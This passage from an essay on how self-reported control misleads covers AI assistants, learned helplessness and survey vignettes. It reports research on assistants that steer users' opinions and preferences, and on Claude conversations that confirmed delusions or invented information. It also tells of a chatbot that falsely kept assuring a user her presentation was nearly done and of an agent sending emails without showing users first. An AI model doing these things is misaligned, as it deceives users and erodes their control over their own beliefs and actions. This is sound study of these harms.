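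Only the people who still want the mountains could reveal the problem. Without help, 80% of them got there, but only 15% do with the steering assistant. They are a tenth of its users, so their complaints barely change the average.

The last row of the table is based on the assumption that everyone who first wanted the sea still does. Of 100 people, 50 first wanted the sea, and 45 of them get it. The other 50 first wanted the mountains, but 40 have changed their minds. The steering assistant sends 36 of those 40 and 8.5 of the remaining 10 to the sea, leaving 5.5 in the mountains. So 50.5 of the 100 get what they first wanted, about as many as a coin toss would give. A survey of satisfied customers would not show this, because by the time they answer, most of them want the sea.

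### Suggestions that change opinions

In real cases, it is hard to know what people would have wanted without an assistant. Experimenters can get around this by setting assistants to lean in opposite directions and comparing the people who use them.

In a 2023 study by Jakesch and colleagues, an assistant that favoured one side suggested text as people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Their writing leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) points out that people often don't notice this kind of influence on them.

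*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this can happen even to people who are paying attention. Participants wrote with an assistant whose suggestions favoured particular opinions, and they accepted only ideas they agreed with. But the assistant determined which ideas they saw, and the interface kept drawing their attention to its suggestions. For example, a writer might agree with three arguments for a proposal and three against it. If the assistant suggests only the arguments in favour, she can reject every sentence she dislikes and still end up with a one-sided essay, even though she believes every line.

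If a survey asked her how much control she had over the essay, she could truthfully answer "a great deal." No sentence went in without her consent, and the text fits her own thoughts, one of Wegner and Wheatley's conditions for feeling that she caused it. As with Dahl's company president, her influence looks high if measured from the moment of each decision, but much lower if measured from what she would have argued on her own. The survey question doesn't specify which of the two to report, and she can see only the first.

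Good advice also changes opinions, and a person who changes their mind for good reasons has not lost control. But in experiments like that of Jakesch and colleagues, the experimenters chose in advance which side the assistant would favor. If people's views differ according to that choice, the choice has affected their opinions independently of the merits of the case. *Reactive Writers* describes how people wrote and does not strictly establish causes. Its findings may also depend on the assistant having strong opinions, so they apply less clearly to ordinary autocomplete, which does not favor a side.

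### Approval and regret in real conversations

Laboratory studies cannot show how often something like this happens in daily use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of it in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They count a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it leaves a person with false beliefs, value judgements that aren't really theirs, or actions that go against their values. The first two concern how people come to want something, and the third whether what happens matches what they want.

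Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could mislead them into thinking the land is scrub, pressure them into putting economic needs above nature, or leave their beliefs and values alone but draft a public comment that misstates their position. The steering assistant's 90% applies to the first two cases, and its 0.85 applies to the third.

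A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, or signs that a conversation could have such effects. They had a language model rate each conversation, and its ratings were within one severity level of human ratings more than 95% of the time. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed delusions or made up information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

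The researchers measured approval in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, which users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Users gave more thumbs up than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential of each of the three kinds. Approval was also above average when users had visibly adopted a false belief and acted on it. It was well below average when users had sent a message Claude drafted, or adopted its moral judgement, and showed signs that this had gone against their values.

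Some of those users wrote things like "I should have listened to my own intuition" after sending a partner or relative words that did not sound like them. The researchers used regret as one of the signs to identify these cases, which partly explains the low approval. The result for false beliefs is more informative, because most people who had adopted one still believed it, had noticed nothing wrong, and liked the conversation.

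A thumbs up is a different judgement from a report of control, but people make both after seeing the result. These ratings also come only from people who chose to give one, they apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. Regret is even harder to count, because someone who regrets a message may never tell the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues found messages and other actions that went against users' values in 0.018% of conversations, and they treat that figure as a lower bound for this reason.

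Approval matters for more than measurement, because developers also train assistants partly on it. They often guide training with scores from a preference model, which learns to predict which answers people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues generated 32 answers to each of 360 invented conversations designed to tempt Claude into taking over the user's judgement. Choosing the answers that a standard preference model scored highest did not reduce the share of disempowering answers, or increase it much. This suggests that training on approval would do little to correct an assistant that steers its users.

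### What daily users report

In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) directly asked 51 daily chatbot users in New York, Berlin and Singapore how AI had changed their ability to act. Between April and June 2025, participants recorded video diaries about their use of AI, and the researchers interviewed each of them at home or at work for about two hours. The study looked at people's general sense of being able to act and shape their lives, which is broader than felt control.

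Most participants in Beacock and colleagues' study said that AI had strengthened their agency. They described gains in getting tasks done, thinking clearly, managing emotions and dealing with other people. Fewer described gains in what the researchers call structural agency, the ability to find one's way through institutions and shape them. Koh, whose son needed support for autism, was one who did. After learning about the condition with a chatbot's help, he could judge whether clinicians were worth their fees, and said "I no longer feel that I'm out of control."

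Some gains are easy to believe. Liam photographed a broken door, the chatbot named the part he needed, and he fixed the door. Others are harder to assess. Angela credited her chatbot with reversing her prediabetes, helping her leave her partner and getting an abusive manager fired. Charmaine thought that better emails had brought her more respect and higher pay. Neither of them could see what would have happened without the chatbot. The manager might have been fired anyway, and Charmaine might have received the same raise.

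Failures did surprisingly little to reduce felt control. Rhonda asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly assured her that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt that over time it had raised her from 60% to more than 80% of her potential. In Wen's experiment, success on a single trial raised the rating for that trial, whereas Rhonda was judging months of use, and one bad result hardly changed her view.

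Participants whose lives were unstable, for example because they had little money or few people to rely on, tended to report the largest gains in felt control. Isaac, who already felt in charge of his life and used AI only to look things up, reported no gain. The participants with unstable lives may have had the most to gain because they had less help from elsewhere. They may also have wanted the chatbot to help so badly that they overrated it. Interviews alone cannot separate these explanations, and a survey comparing people who use AI for everything with people who use it only at work would have the same problem.

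Beacock and colleagues say that some of the gains may be illusory, or may come with a loss of skills that people will need later. Several participants had the same worry. The study's sample also did not include people who had tried chatbots and given up, which makes gains more likely to appear.

### When a higher answer is right

A person who reports more control after getting an assistant may be right. Someone who hires a good lawyer has more influence over a contract than someone who negotiates alone, even though the lawyer writes every clause. Liam likewise had more influence over his door, and the faithful assistant in the example doubled its users' influence while they did less of the work. Sharma and colleagues make a similar point about deference. A patient relies on a doctor for prescriptions and for much of what they know about their own illness, but whether this disempowers them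 depends on whether the doctor does what the patient would consider best.

This objection also weakens the usual reading of Wen's experiment. The researchers say that the help reduced the students' actual control by about 42%, because the computer ignored that share of their commands. But the students wanted the dot in the square, so a command that would have sent it elsewhere was a mistake by their own standards. Their influence depends on whether the dot would have gone somewhere else if they had wanted it to. Moving it elsewhere would have been difficult, because the computer steered toward the square whatever the student wanted and blocked turns away from it. But no student had a reason to try, since they all had the same instructions. The experiment shows that ratings did not follow the share of commands carried out, but it does not show that the ratings were too high.

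To test whether ratings of control follow influence, researchers have to let people want different things or vary whether their choices affect what happens. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) varied whether choices had an effect. Fifty people played an online game in which a ghost moved left or right and won or lost points. In one condition, players pressed the left or right arrow key, a computer voice repeated the direction, and the ghost moved that way. In the other, they pressed the space bar, and the computer picked the direction at random.

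Players who had chosen the direction mostly said that they had caused the ghost's movement. Players who had only pressed the space bar mostly said they hadn't, even when the random move had won them points. Unlike in Wen's experiment, a good result was not enough to produce felt control, probably because the players knew whether they had given a direction, while Wen's students couldn't tell which of their keypresses had counted. The researchers also measured temporal binding, which showed no difference between the two conditions and no sign of felt control over the ghost's movement in either.

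Didion and colleagues conclude that people can judge their part in a computer's actions sensibly if they stop to think about it, and that designers should encourage them to stop and think. This supports asking people about control, but in the game, a specific instruction always worked. In Anthropic's trial market, Brian's instruction to bargain hard was just as specific, and such instructions made hardly any difference to what buyers paid. If people credit themselves because they gave a clear order, their reports of control will be accurate when the system obeys and too high when it doesn't.

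### When help lowers felt control

Assistance can also lower felt control, as it did in Berberian's flight simulator and in the circle game with Bobby. Didion and colleagues describe earlier work by Coyle and others in which a little help from a computer left people's sense of agency intact, while a lot of help lowered it even though it brought them closer to their goals. Pagliari and colleagues review research by Caspar and colleagues, which found that people who give orders to another person also feel less agency than people who act for themselves.

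These findings may be consistent with Wen's if people credit themselves with good results only while they still do part of the work. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability* (Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian, 2023) cites a study by Ueda and colleagues that varied the level of automation. At low and medium levels, more automation improved performance and raised felt control. Above about 90% automation, performance kept improving but felt control fell, apparently because participants no longer saw the success as their own.

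If something similar happens outside the laboratory, a person who gets almost no help and a person whose assistant does nearly everything could give the same answer on a survey. A population that gradually handed over more of its decisions might first report more control and later less, even if its influence had fallen all along. Few laboratory tasks resemble real delegation, so nobody knows where the turning point would be for shopping or correspondence, or whether there is one.

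Designers can also restore some felt control without giving back any decisions. In an experiment by Vantrepotte and colleagues, people had to steer clear of a cloud of moving dots, and on some trials the computer chose the direction for them. Their sense of agency was stronger overall when the system displayed its confidence in each option, even though the display gave them no more say on the trials where the computer chose. However, the researchers measured agency only through time estimates, so the interpretation of this result depends on what temporal binding measures.

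AI help with writing can reduce people's sense of ownership, which is close to control but a separate judgement. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, cite research in which people felt less ownership of text they published after an AI had written it for them, and young professionals felt less accomplished when ChatGPT did the challenging part. People who tried Wang and Pushkarna's image tool felt more agency but, on average, slightly less authorship. Researchers who asked only about control would miss that loss, but if they asked only about ownership, they could mistake useful help for a loss of influence.

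Wheeler and colleagues also asked 289 US adults how they would want AI agents to handle tasks such as booking travel or dealing with symptoms of illness. Many were happy for an agent to do most of the work as long as they kept the final say. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) studied an agent that could act without the user's final say. Twenty computer science students gave five everyday tasks to OpenClaw, which can read files and send emails by itself. The students regretted actions that it took without showing them first, even when they rated the result a success. The task that worried them most was sending an email to a professor, which can't be undone. On a five-point scale, their trust in the agent for that task averaged 3.10, and their wish for it to ask before acting averaged 4.65.

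People notice some losses of control even when the results are good, mainly when an agent does something they can see and cannot undo. A request for approval would address that concern, but it would increase their influence only if they read what they were approving and sometimes said no. A student who approves every email to a professor without reading it probably feels more in control than one whose agent sends emails without asking, but has no more influence over what the professor receives.

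## How resignation lowers reported control

People who ask for something many times and never get it usually stop asking. If a survey then asks how much control they have, they will probably choose a low number. That number may be right, but circumstances change, and people who no longer ask can't find out whether asking has started to work. Psychologists call this kind of giving up learned helplessness and have studied it since the 1960s, when they first saw it in dogs.

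### From failure to passivity

Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, describe early experiments that Seligman and Maier ran on dogs. Dogs in one group could end each electric shock by pressing a panel. Each dog in a second group was paired with one in the first and got identical shocks, which stopped only when its partner's did. A third group got no shocks. Later, the researchers put all the dogs in a box where they could escape a shock by jumping over a low barrier. The first and third groups learned to jump, and the second did not. In another experiment, dogs that had first received shocks they could end still learned to escape after a series of shocks they could not end.

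Seligman and Maier explained this by comparing two probabilities, much as Dahl did for power. One is the probability that a shock stops if the dog acts, and the other is the probability that it stops if the dog does not. If the two are equal, the dog's actions have no effect on whether the shock stops. They argued that the dog learns this and expects it to remain true, so it has little reason to try. Having learned this, the dog is also slower to notice when its actions do have an effect in a new place.

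Hiroto and Seligman (1975) tried the same design on people. Some heard an unpleasant tone that they could stop, others heard one that they couldn't, and further groups worked on solvable or unsolvable problems. Those who had faced inescapable tones or unsolvable problems did worse on later tasks, even tasks of a different kind, such as anagrams after tones. By analogy, someone who has failed to get a bank's automated system to correct a mistake might put less effort into arguing with an insurance company's system.

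These experiments measured whether animals and people kept trying. The researchers proposed that the subjects stopped because they believed trying was useless, but dogs cannot report what they believe. The effect in animals also faded within two or three days, which is hard to reconcile with a lasting belief.

The theory's founders later reversed it. In *Learned helplessness at fifty* (2016), Maier and Seligman conclude that passivity is the unlearned response to prolonged unpleasant events and that animals learn control. The evidence comes mostly from rats, some of which can stop shocks by turning a wheel. Shocks that a rat can't stop strongly activate serotonin cells in the brainstem, which inhibit escape. When turning the wheel stops the shocks, the prefrontal cortex detects the connection and quiets these cells. Activating the cells with a drug makes rats passive even without shocks.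 Learning control also changes how a rat's brain responds to later shocks, which would explain why early experience of control protected the dogs. *Is Learned Helplessness Learned*, a commentary on the revision, argues that this evidence is not enough to rule out learned helplessness.

On the original account, people who have failed often should report little control in a survey. On the revised account, people who have rarely had success that depended on their own actions might do so too. Someone whose software arranges everything well has no failures to learn from but also few experiences of control, and might give up sooner once the software starts making bad decisions. This is speculation, because the default passivity appears in animals under prolonged distress, and nobody has shown that comfortable delegation has a similar effect.

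### Wanting control and not trying

Draper and Turow (2019), in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, describe people who want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. They consider this resignation a rational response to consumer surveillance, and argue that companies encourage it through their routine practices. A woman who has refused tracking on hundreds of websites and still sees advertisements for the shoes she looked at last week has some reason to think refusing is a waste of time. Grover, Widera and Ananny (2025), in *Data disaffection*, put more weight on shared feelings and on the institutions that teach people to accept data collection as inevitable.

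Unlike people who don't care, resigned people still want control. Both groups may say they have little control over their data, and neither does much about it. To tell them apart in a survey, researchers must ask both how much control people have and whether they want more.

In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults how much control they had over whether AI plays a part in their lives, and whether they wanted more. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that 13% said they had a lot of control, 30% said some, and 57% said little or none. A chapter of the same study, *AI in Americans’ lives* (2025), reports that 61% wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, 17% were comfortable with what they had, and 21% were unsure.

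These totals do not show how many people are resigned in Draper and Turow's sense. Since 57% and 61% add up to 118%, at least 18% of adults must have felt that they had little control and also wanted more. The share could be as high as 57%. Even these people may not have given up, because neither question is about what they have tried.

The figures don't show how much influence people have, either. Many of the low answers are probably accurate, since hardly anyone has a say in whether their bank or employer uses AI. In *Americans and AI 2026*, by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 60% of the US adults surveyed in February 2026 said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, which search engines often display without anyone asking. The Pew question is also about whether AI is used, not about the results. The woman whose agent sells everything she mentions chose to use the agent,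 so she could truthfully report a lot of control over its use but have no influence over what it sells.

The share of people wanting more control rose by six points in a year. They may have lost influence, or come to care more about the influence they had. They may also have become more aware of AI, since the share who had heard a lot about it rose by seven points that year, to 47%. People who want control do not necessarily want to do everything themselves, since 73% would let AI help at least a little with daily activities.

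In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report a poll in which about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. But Gottfried and colleagues found in 2026 that 67% of the people they surveyed had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Many people thus want the government to keep AI under control but doubt that it will do so effectively. A daily chatbot user expressed a similar doubt, telling Beacock and colleagues of "a feeling of powerlessness" about AI's effect on society. These doubts may be justified, but a poll can't show whether they are.

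### Are low answers more accurate?

If good results lead people to overrate their control, those who report little control might be judging it more accurately. The best-known evidence comes from four experiments that Alloy and Abramson published in 1979. On each trial, a student chose whether to press a button, and then a green light came on or stayed off. Afterwards the student rated how much control they had over the light. When the button had no effect on the light, students who were not depressed tended to overestimate their control. Mildly depressed students gave ratings closer to zero, though not exactly zero, according to *Testing for depressive realism in a clinically depressed sample*. Psychologists named this effect depressive realism.

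In *Sadder ≠ Wiser* (2022), Dev, Moore and colleagues repeated the task in a preregistered study of 246 online workers and 134 students. Participants played 40 rounds in one of three conditions. In two of them, the button had no effect and the light came on either a quarter or three quarters of the time. In the third, pressing the button helped, and the light came on after three quarters of presses. Depressive symptoms were not reliably related to overestimating control. According to Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*, the more depressed online workers, if anything, overestimated their control more, and anxiety may explain this. Among the students, depression made little difference.

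A critic quoted in Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?* objects that the team repeated only the second of the four original experiments, which had the least robust findings, and that the effect appears only under certain conditions. That is a fair limit on what one failed replication can show, and some later studies have found the effect. In *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control*, participants with few depressive symptoms gave their control an average rating of 14.90 and those with more symptoms gave it 1.16, when the right answer was 0, but the difference barely reached statistical significance. A 2012 meta-analysis by Moore and Fresco (a different Moore) found an overall effect of 0.07 standard deviations. With a gap that small, a randomly chosen depressed participant would look more realistic than a randomly chosen other participant only about 52 times in 100.

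Where the effect does appear, it may come from how much people act rather than how accurately they judge their control. In *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect*, Blanco, Matute and Vadillo (2012) had 49 students try to make a flash reappear on a screen by pressing the space bar. The computer had fixed the sequence in advance, and 38 of the 50 flashes came back quickly, which the students took as success. On average they rated their control at 37 out of 100, though the correct rating was 0. Students with more depressive symptoms gave somewhat lower ratings, but they also pressed less often, and once the researchers took pressing into account, symptoms no longer predicted the ratings.

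Students who press on nearly every trial learn little about what happens when they don't press. A student who presses on 45 of the 50 trials will see about 34 quick flashes after a press, but has only five trials without one for comparison. A student who presses on 25 trials will see about 19 quick flashes with a press and 19 without, and can tell that the key does nothing. In a second study, Blanco and colleagues used instructions to change how often people pressed. One group pressed on 48% of trials and rated their control at 26, while the other pressed on 65% and rated it at 31. Mood no longer predicted the rating in either group. The difference between the groups was small, and both ratings were still far from zero.

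The students who pressed the button about half the time were in the best position to judge its effect. Someone who never presses it can't learn what pressing does, because a button that works would look the same to them as one that doesn't.

*Depressive realism and clinical depression* likewise reports that clinically depressed patients were no more likely than other people to reason correctly from the evidence. Their judgements were consistently more negative, and when they seemed more accurate, it was largely because the patients had applied the wrong rule to less accurate information. A person who always reports little control will be right whenever they have little, so researchers who treat low answers as the honest ones are assuming what they set out to measure.

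### Low answers that make themselves true

The influence of someone who has given up is easy to calculate. If a person's wishes affect the outcome only through what they do,

influence = a × c

where a is how much more often they act when they want the outcome than when they don't, and c is how much acting raises the probability of the outcome. The experiments with dogs varied c. Giving up lowers a, and if a is zero, influence is zero however large c is.

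Suppose a warehouse uses software to assign shifts. For years it ignored all requests for changes, and a worker named Marta stopped making them. The company then installs a better system, which grants 70% of requests and changes 10% of shifts without a request. If Marta asked whenever she wanted a change, her influence would be 1 × (0.7 − 0.1) = 0.6. Because she never asks, it is 0. She rates her control over her shifts 1 out of 10, which is accurate by the influence formula but badly underrates the influence she could have just by filling in a form.

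She expects her shifts to change one time in ten, at random, and they do, so nothing in her experience will correct her. *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, a review of the research, describes helplessness as seeing no control "despite the fact that control might still be possible". People who overrate their control have an advantage because they keep asking and will notice when asking starts to work.

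Bad luck can make people give up, just as bad software can. Suppose 1,000 workers use a system that grants 40% of requests, and anyone whose first three requests fail gives up for good. The chance of three refusals in a row is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, so about 216 workers stop asking. Their influence falls to zero, while the other 784 keep an influence of 0.4. If the 216 report little control, a manager might conclude that the software treats them worse than their colleagues, although it treats everyone the same.

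The same could happen to people who use AI agents. Someone who finds that an agent ignores corrections will stop making them, and may not start again after an update that makes the agent follow them.

It doesn't help to ask Marta whether she could change a shift if she wished, as the researchers Alkire discusses would, because she would sincerely say no. A better question is "When did you last ask for a change, and what happened?" The answer can show whether a worker rates their control at 1 because the current software refused them last week or, like Marta, because of software that the company has already replaced.

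### Lower hopes, higher answers

Resignation can also raise reported control. The philosopher Jon Elster named *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are too sour to eat. Elster argued that people's preferences often adapt to what they can get, without their choosing or noticing it. He distinguished this adaptation from deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics recommended.

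Amartya Sen warned that the same tendency can mislead anyone who measures well-being by asking people how they feel. Those who have been poor or powerless for a long time may learn to take pleasure in small mercies and stop complaining. He also noted that people in Kerala, the Indian state with the longest life expectancy, reported more illness than people in Bihar, where lives were much shorter. Better schooling and medical care probably made Keralans more likely to recognise an illness and expect treatment.

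A similar adjustment could affect answers about control. Suppose Paul, a delivery driver, cares about ten decisions in his working day, such as his route, the order of his stops and when he eats lunch. An app makes all ten, and its choices happen to match his wishes in three, or 30%. He rates his control at 4. After a year, he no longer cares about six of the other seven decisions. The app now matches his wishes in three of the four he still cares about, or 75%, and he rates his control at 8. He still has no influence over any of the ten decisions, because the app would make the same choices whatever he wanted.

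This resembles the steering assistant, which also satisfied people whose wishes had changed. Paul's app never tried to persuade him, so a search of its messages for manipulation would find nothing. His higher answer also differs from recalibration, in which the meaning he gives an 8 would change. He may mean what he always meant by it and have fewer wishes for the app to frustrate. The woman on a very low income who told Burchardt and colleagues that she had a lot of control because she alone decided what to buy may have made the same adjustment. She may equally have been comparing herself with people who have to consult a partner.

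The question that failed with Marta works better with Paul. If an interviewer asks him whether he could take a different route tomorrow if he wanted to, he will say no, and we will read his 8 very differently. The interviewer has to name the route, because if Paul defines control for himself, he will think of the few things he still cares about. A survey that asks everyone about the same list of decisions each year is therefore less prone to this problem than one that asks about life as a whole.

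Wanting less isn't always a loss, though. A driver who never cared about routes, or who decided to save his energy for his children, has not resigned himself to anything. To tell him apart from Paul, an interviewer could ask whether he stopped caring before or after the app took over the decision. People may misremember, especially if Elster is right that they don't notice the change, so it would be better to have asked the same people what they wanted before the app arrived.

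In a national survey, answers like Marta's and Paul's can offset each other. If both had started at 4, their average would have risen to 4.5, and a researcher looking only at the trend would see a small improvement even though neither had gained any influence.

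## How a feeling of control becomes a point on a scale

Marta answered 1 and Paul answered 8, and each was expressing what they felt. But two people who feel the same amount of control can also choose different numbers, because each has to decide how much control counts as an 8. King, Murray and colleagues (2004) explain this problem with the example of age in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*. Suppose a survey let people describe their age only as child, young adult, middle-aged or elderly. A 45-year-old in a place where few people live long might answer "elderly", while another in a rich country would answer "middle-aged". Both know their age, but they have different thresholds, the points at which they switch from one answer to the next.

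When measuring age, researchers can avoid the problem by asking for a date of birth. There is no equivalent question for felt control, so King and colleagues tried to measure the thresholds.

### China and Mexico

Their best-known test comes from a pilot survey of 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican ones, completed for the World Health Organization in June 2002. Interviewers asked how much say people had "in getting the government to address issues that interest" them, a common question about external political efficacy. The possible answers were no say at all, little say, some say, a lot of say and unlimited say.

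Chinese respondents reported more say than Mexican respondents. Yet Mexicans had recently voted their ruling party out of office in an election that observers widely considered free and fair, and nothing like that had happened in China.

Each respondent also rated five invented people with the same question and the same five answers. All five lack clean drinking water, but their prospects of getting the government to act differ:

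- Alison and her neighbours support an opposition candidate who has promised to help and looks certain to win.
- Imelda and her neighbours are collecting signatures for a petition to the political parties.
- Jane thinks it pointless to vote for the party that has promised to help, because the government is sure to win.
- Toshiro's local leaders could solve the problem, but put industrial development first.
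- Moses cannot vote, believes that nobody in government cares, and suffers in silence.

These descriptions are the anchoring vignettes. Moses has the same amount of say whoever reads about him, so if Chinese and Mexican respondents rate him differently, they are probably using the answer choices differently. When King and colleagues compared people's ratings of themselves with their ratings of the vignettes, the order of the two countries reversed. As many as 40% of the Chinese respondents had rated themselves as having less say than Moses.

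The size of the reversal comes from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex and schooling. The model treats each answer as a rough reading of an underlying amount of say, which varies among otherwise similar people with a standard deviation of 1. It placed Chinese respondents 0.67 standard deviations above Mexican ones without the vignettes and 0.36 below them with the vignettes. For a pair of people, one from each country, matched on age, sex and schooling, the model implies that the Chinese respondent would have more say about 68 times in 100 without the vignettes and about 40 times in 100 with them.

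In the model, the difference came from the thresholds respondents used for each answer. Chinese respondents switched from "no say at all" to "little say" at a level about one standard deviation lower than Mexican respondents did, and their other thresholds were lower too. Although they had less say, they reported more because they needed so much less before calling it "some" or "a lot".

These were pilot samples, and King and colleagues claim to describe only the provinces they surveyed. The public data file, *mexchn*, leaves out people with missing details such as age or schooling, and has valid answers from only 371 Chinese respondents. The researchers had no independent measure of how much say respondents had. They trusted the corrected order because it matched what they already knew about the two governments, but too strong a correction would have produced the same order.

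### Ranking an answer against the vignettes

The simplest form of the correction needs no statistical model. Suppose Ana and Ben rate their control from 1 to 10, then use the same scale to rate the control of two invented people.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Own control | 4 | 3 |
| Vignette with less control | 3 | 1 |
| Vignette with more control | 5 | 2 |
| Position relative to the vignettes | between them | above both |

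Ana rated her own control higher than Ben rated his. But she rated herself between the two invented people, and Ben rated himself above both. If Ana and Ben see the invented people the same way, Ben feels more in control than Ana and uses lower numbers for everybody.

A researcher turns this into a new scale by numbering the possible positions. With two vignettes, someone can be below the first (1), level with it (2), between the two (3), level with the second (4) or above it (5). Ana gets a 3 and Ben gets a 5. J vignettes give 2J + 1 positions, so the three vignettes in *Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality* turned a five-point scale into a seven-point one.

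Some people do not give a clear ranking. If Carla rates herself and both vignettes 4, she is level with both, so her position could be 2, 3 or 4. Putting the vignettes in the wrong order causes the same uncertainty.

The new scale also loses information. If Dora rates the vignettes 1 and 2, as Ben does, but herself 9, she also gets a 5. King and colleagues describe a simplified version that keeps the distances:

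position = (own rating − lower vignette) ÷ (higher vignette − lower vignette)

This puts the lower vignette at 0 and the higher one at 1. Ana is at (4 − 3) ÷ (5 − 3) = 0.5, Ben at (3 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1) = 2, and Dora at 8. The method works only if each person's steps are evenly spaced, so that moving from 2 to 3 takes as much extra control as moving from 8 to 9. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) gives some support for this, as it found that most people use such scales evenly or depart from even spacing only mildly. But Ana's steps may still be a different size from Ben's, so we need the vignettes to compare their answers.

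### What the correction assumes

King and colleagues state two assumptions. Response consistency means that people use the scale the same way for themselves as for the people in the vignettes. If Ana sets a higher standard for "a lot" of control when rating herself than when rating a stranger, comparing her 4 with her vignette ratings is misleading. Vignette equivalence means that everyone reads a given vignette as describing the same level of the same thing, apart from random error.

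Both assumptions can fail. When the researchers tried out a vignette about a healthy person who could run 20 kilometres, some people in sub-Saharan Africa thought that anyone who would consider running that far must be peculiar or even mentally ill, and judged the runner less healthy than somebody who could manage only five. Grol-Prokopczyk (2014), in *Age and Sex Effects in Anchoring Vignette Studies*, describes a failure of response consistency in a long-running Wisconsin study. The study asked respondents to imagine the invented people as being their own age, but older respondents seem to have pictured someone younger and judged them by stricter standards. After the correction, health implausibly no longer appeared to get worse with age.

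The water vignettes could have a similar problem. Most of them involve elections or parties, and people who have never seen an opposition win may understand Alison's prospects differently from people who have just seen one. King and colleagues found that the model put the five vignettes in the expected order, from Alison down to Moses. But the estimates were close together, with Alison at 1.28 and Moses at 0.62, while the random error in how one respondent perceives a vignette had a standard deviation of about 0.79. Given these figures, about 28% of respondents would perceive Moses as having more say than Alison. Such errors largely cancel out in a comparison of hundreds of people, but they make any one person's corrected answer unreliable.

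The model also assumes that people judge their own level correctly on average. This may be reasonable for eyesight but is doubtful for delegation, since people systematically misjudged their control in the experiments with secret help and unfamiliar partners. Vignettes can show how someone translates felt control into reported control, but not whether the felt control was justified.

### Tests against harder measures

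The best way to test the correction is on something that researchers can also measure directly. King and colleagues did this with eyesight in China and Slovakia, asking people how much difficulty they had recognising someone they knew across the road and giving half of them an eye chart test. Chinese respondents did considerably worse on the eye chart, but their own ratings were almost the same as those of Slovak respondents. After the ratings were corrected with vignettes, they also showed clearly worse eyesight among Chinese respondents. Because the eye chart uses different units, it confirms the direction of the corrected difference but not its size.

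*Validating the use of anchoring vignettes* (Van Soest, Delaney and colleagues, 2011) found that using the vignettes to correct students' ratings of their own drinking in Ireland brought them closer to more objective reports. The model that assumed response consistency also fitted the data better.

Other tests went badly. Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues (2011), in *Slipping anchor?*, rejected both assumptions for older English people's ratings of their memory and physical abilities, although a less demanding test did not reject response consistency for mental abilities. Hirve, Gómez-Olivé and colleagues (2013), in *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults*, examined people aged 50 and over at eight sites in Africa and Asia. To test response consistency, they estimated people's thresholds twice, once from the vignette ratings and once from self-ratings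 combined with measurements such as the time people took to walk four metres. The two estimates should agree if people use the scale consistently.

They did not agree, and vignette equivalence also failed between countries. It held within some countries, mainly African ones, and failed within others, mainly Asian ones. Hirve and colleagues concluded that vignettes could not make the ratings comparable across these countries. They could test response consistency at only three sites, with 293 people for mobility and 373 for cognition, because the other sites had no physical or mental measurements. Testing response consistency for control would also require an independent measure of control, such as an experiment in which the researchers set each participant's influence.

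Better vignettes may solve part of the problem. In a survey of 1,765 Americans, Grol-Prokopczyk introduced the invented people as "people your age" and gave each one an age close to the respondent's. Both changes seemed to improve response consistency. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022) say that the assumptions often fail, and in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes* they tried using pictures instead of text.

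With evidence this mixed, I would use vignettes first to detect unreliable comparisons. If correcting the answers leaves two groups in the same order, a researcher can have more confidence in that order. If the correction reverses the order, as it does for China and Mexico, the raw order is unreliable, but the corrected one still needs support from other evidence.

### Who uses the scale differently

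The reversal between China and Mexico is an extreme case. Lin and Lee (2023), in *Anchoring Vignettes as a Diagnostic Tool for Cross-National (in)Comparability of Survey Measures*, had about 2,000 people in each of nine European countries place three invented political parties, and then themselves, on an eleven-point scale from left to right. They calculated how much of the variation in ratings of the same party came from the rater's country. Countries differed relatively little in Western Europe, but Lin and Lee found a much more serious problem when they reanalysed the data from China and Mexico. The word "say" may leave more room for different standards than "left" and "right". Voters in the European countries often hear those two words in the news, and the vignettes spelled them out as positions on tax, welfare and other policies.

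Standards can also depend on people's circumstances. Zhou (2024), in *Do people in authoritarian countries have lower standards when evaluating their governments?*, used vignettes in China, Vietnam, Russia, Mexico and the United States. People in the authoritarian countries tended to have lower standards for calling a government trustworthy or responsive. Zhou then compared Beijing with Taipei, which share much of their culture and language but have different political systems, and looked at Taiwan's economic history. Zhou concluded that fast economic growth, rather than authoritarian rule itself, probably lowers people's standards. Because the two cities differ in many ways, this explanation is less certain than the finding that standards differ.

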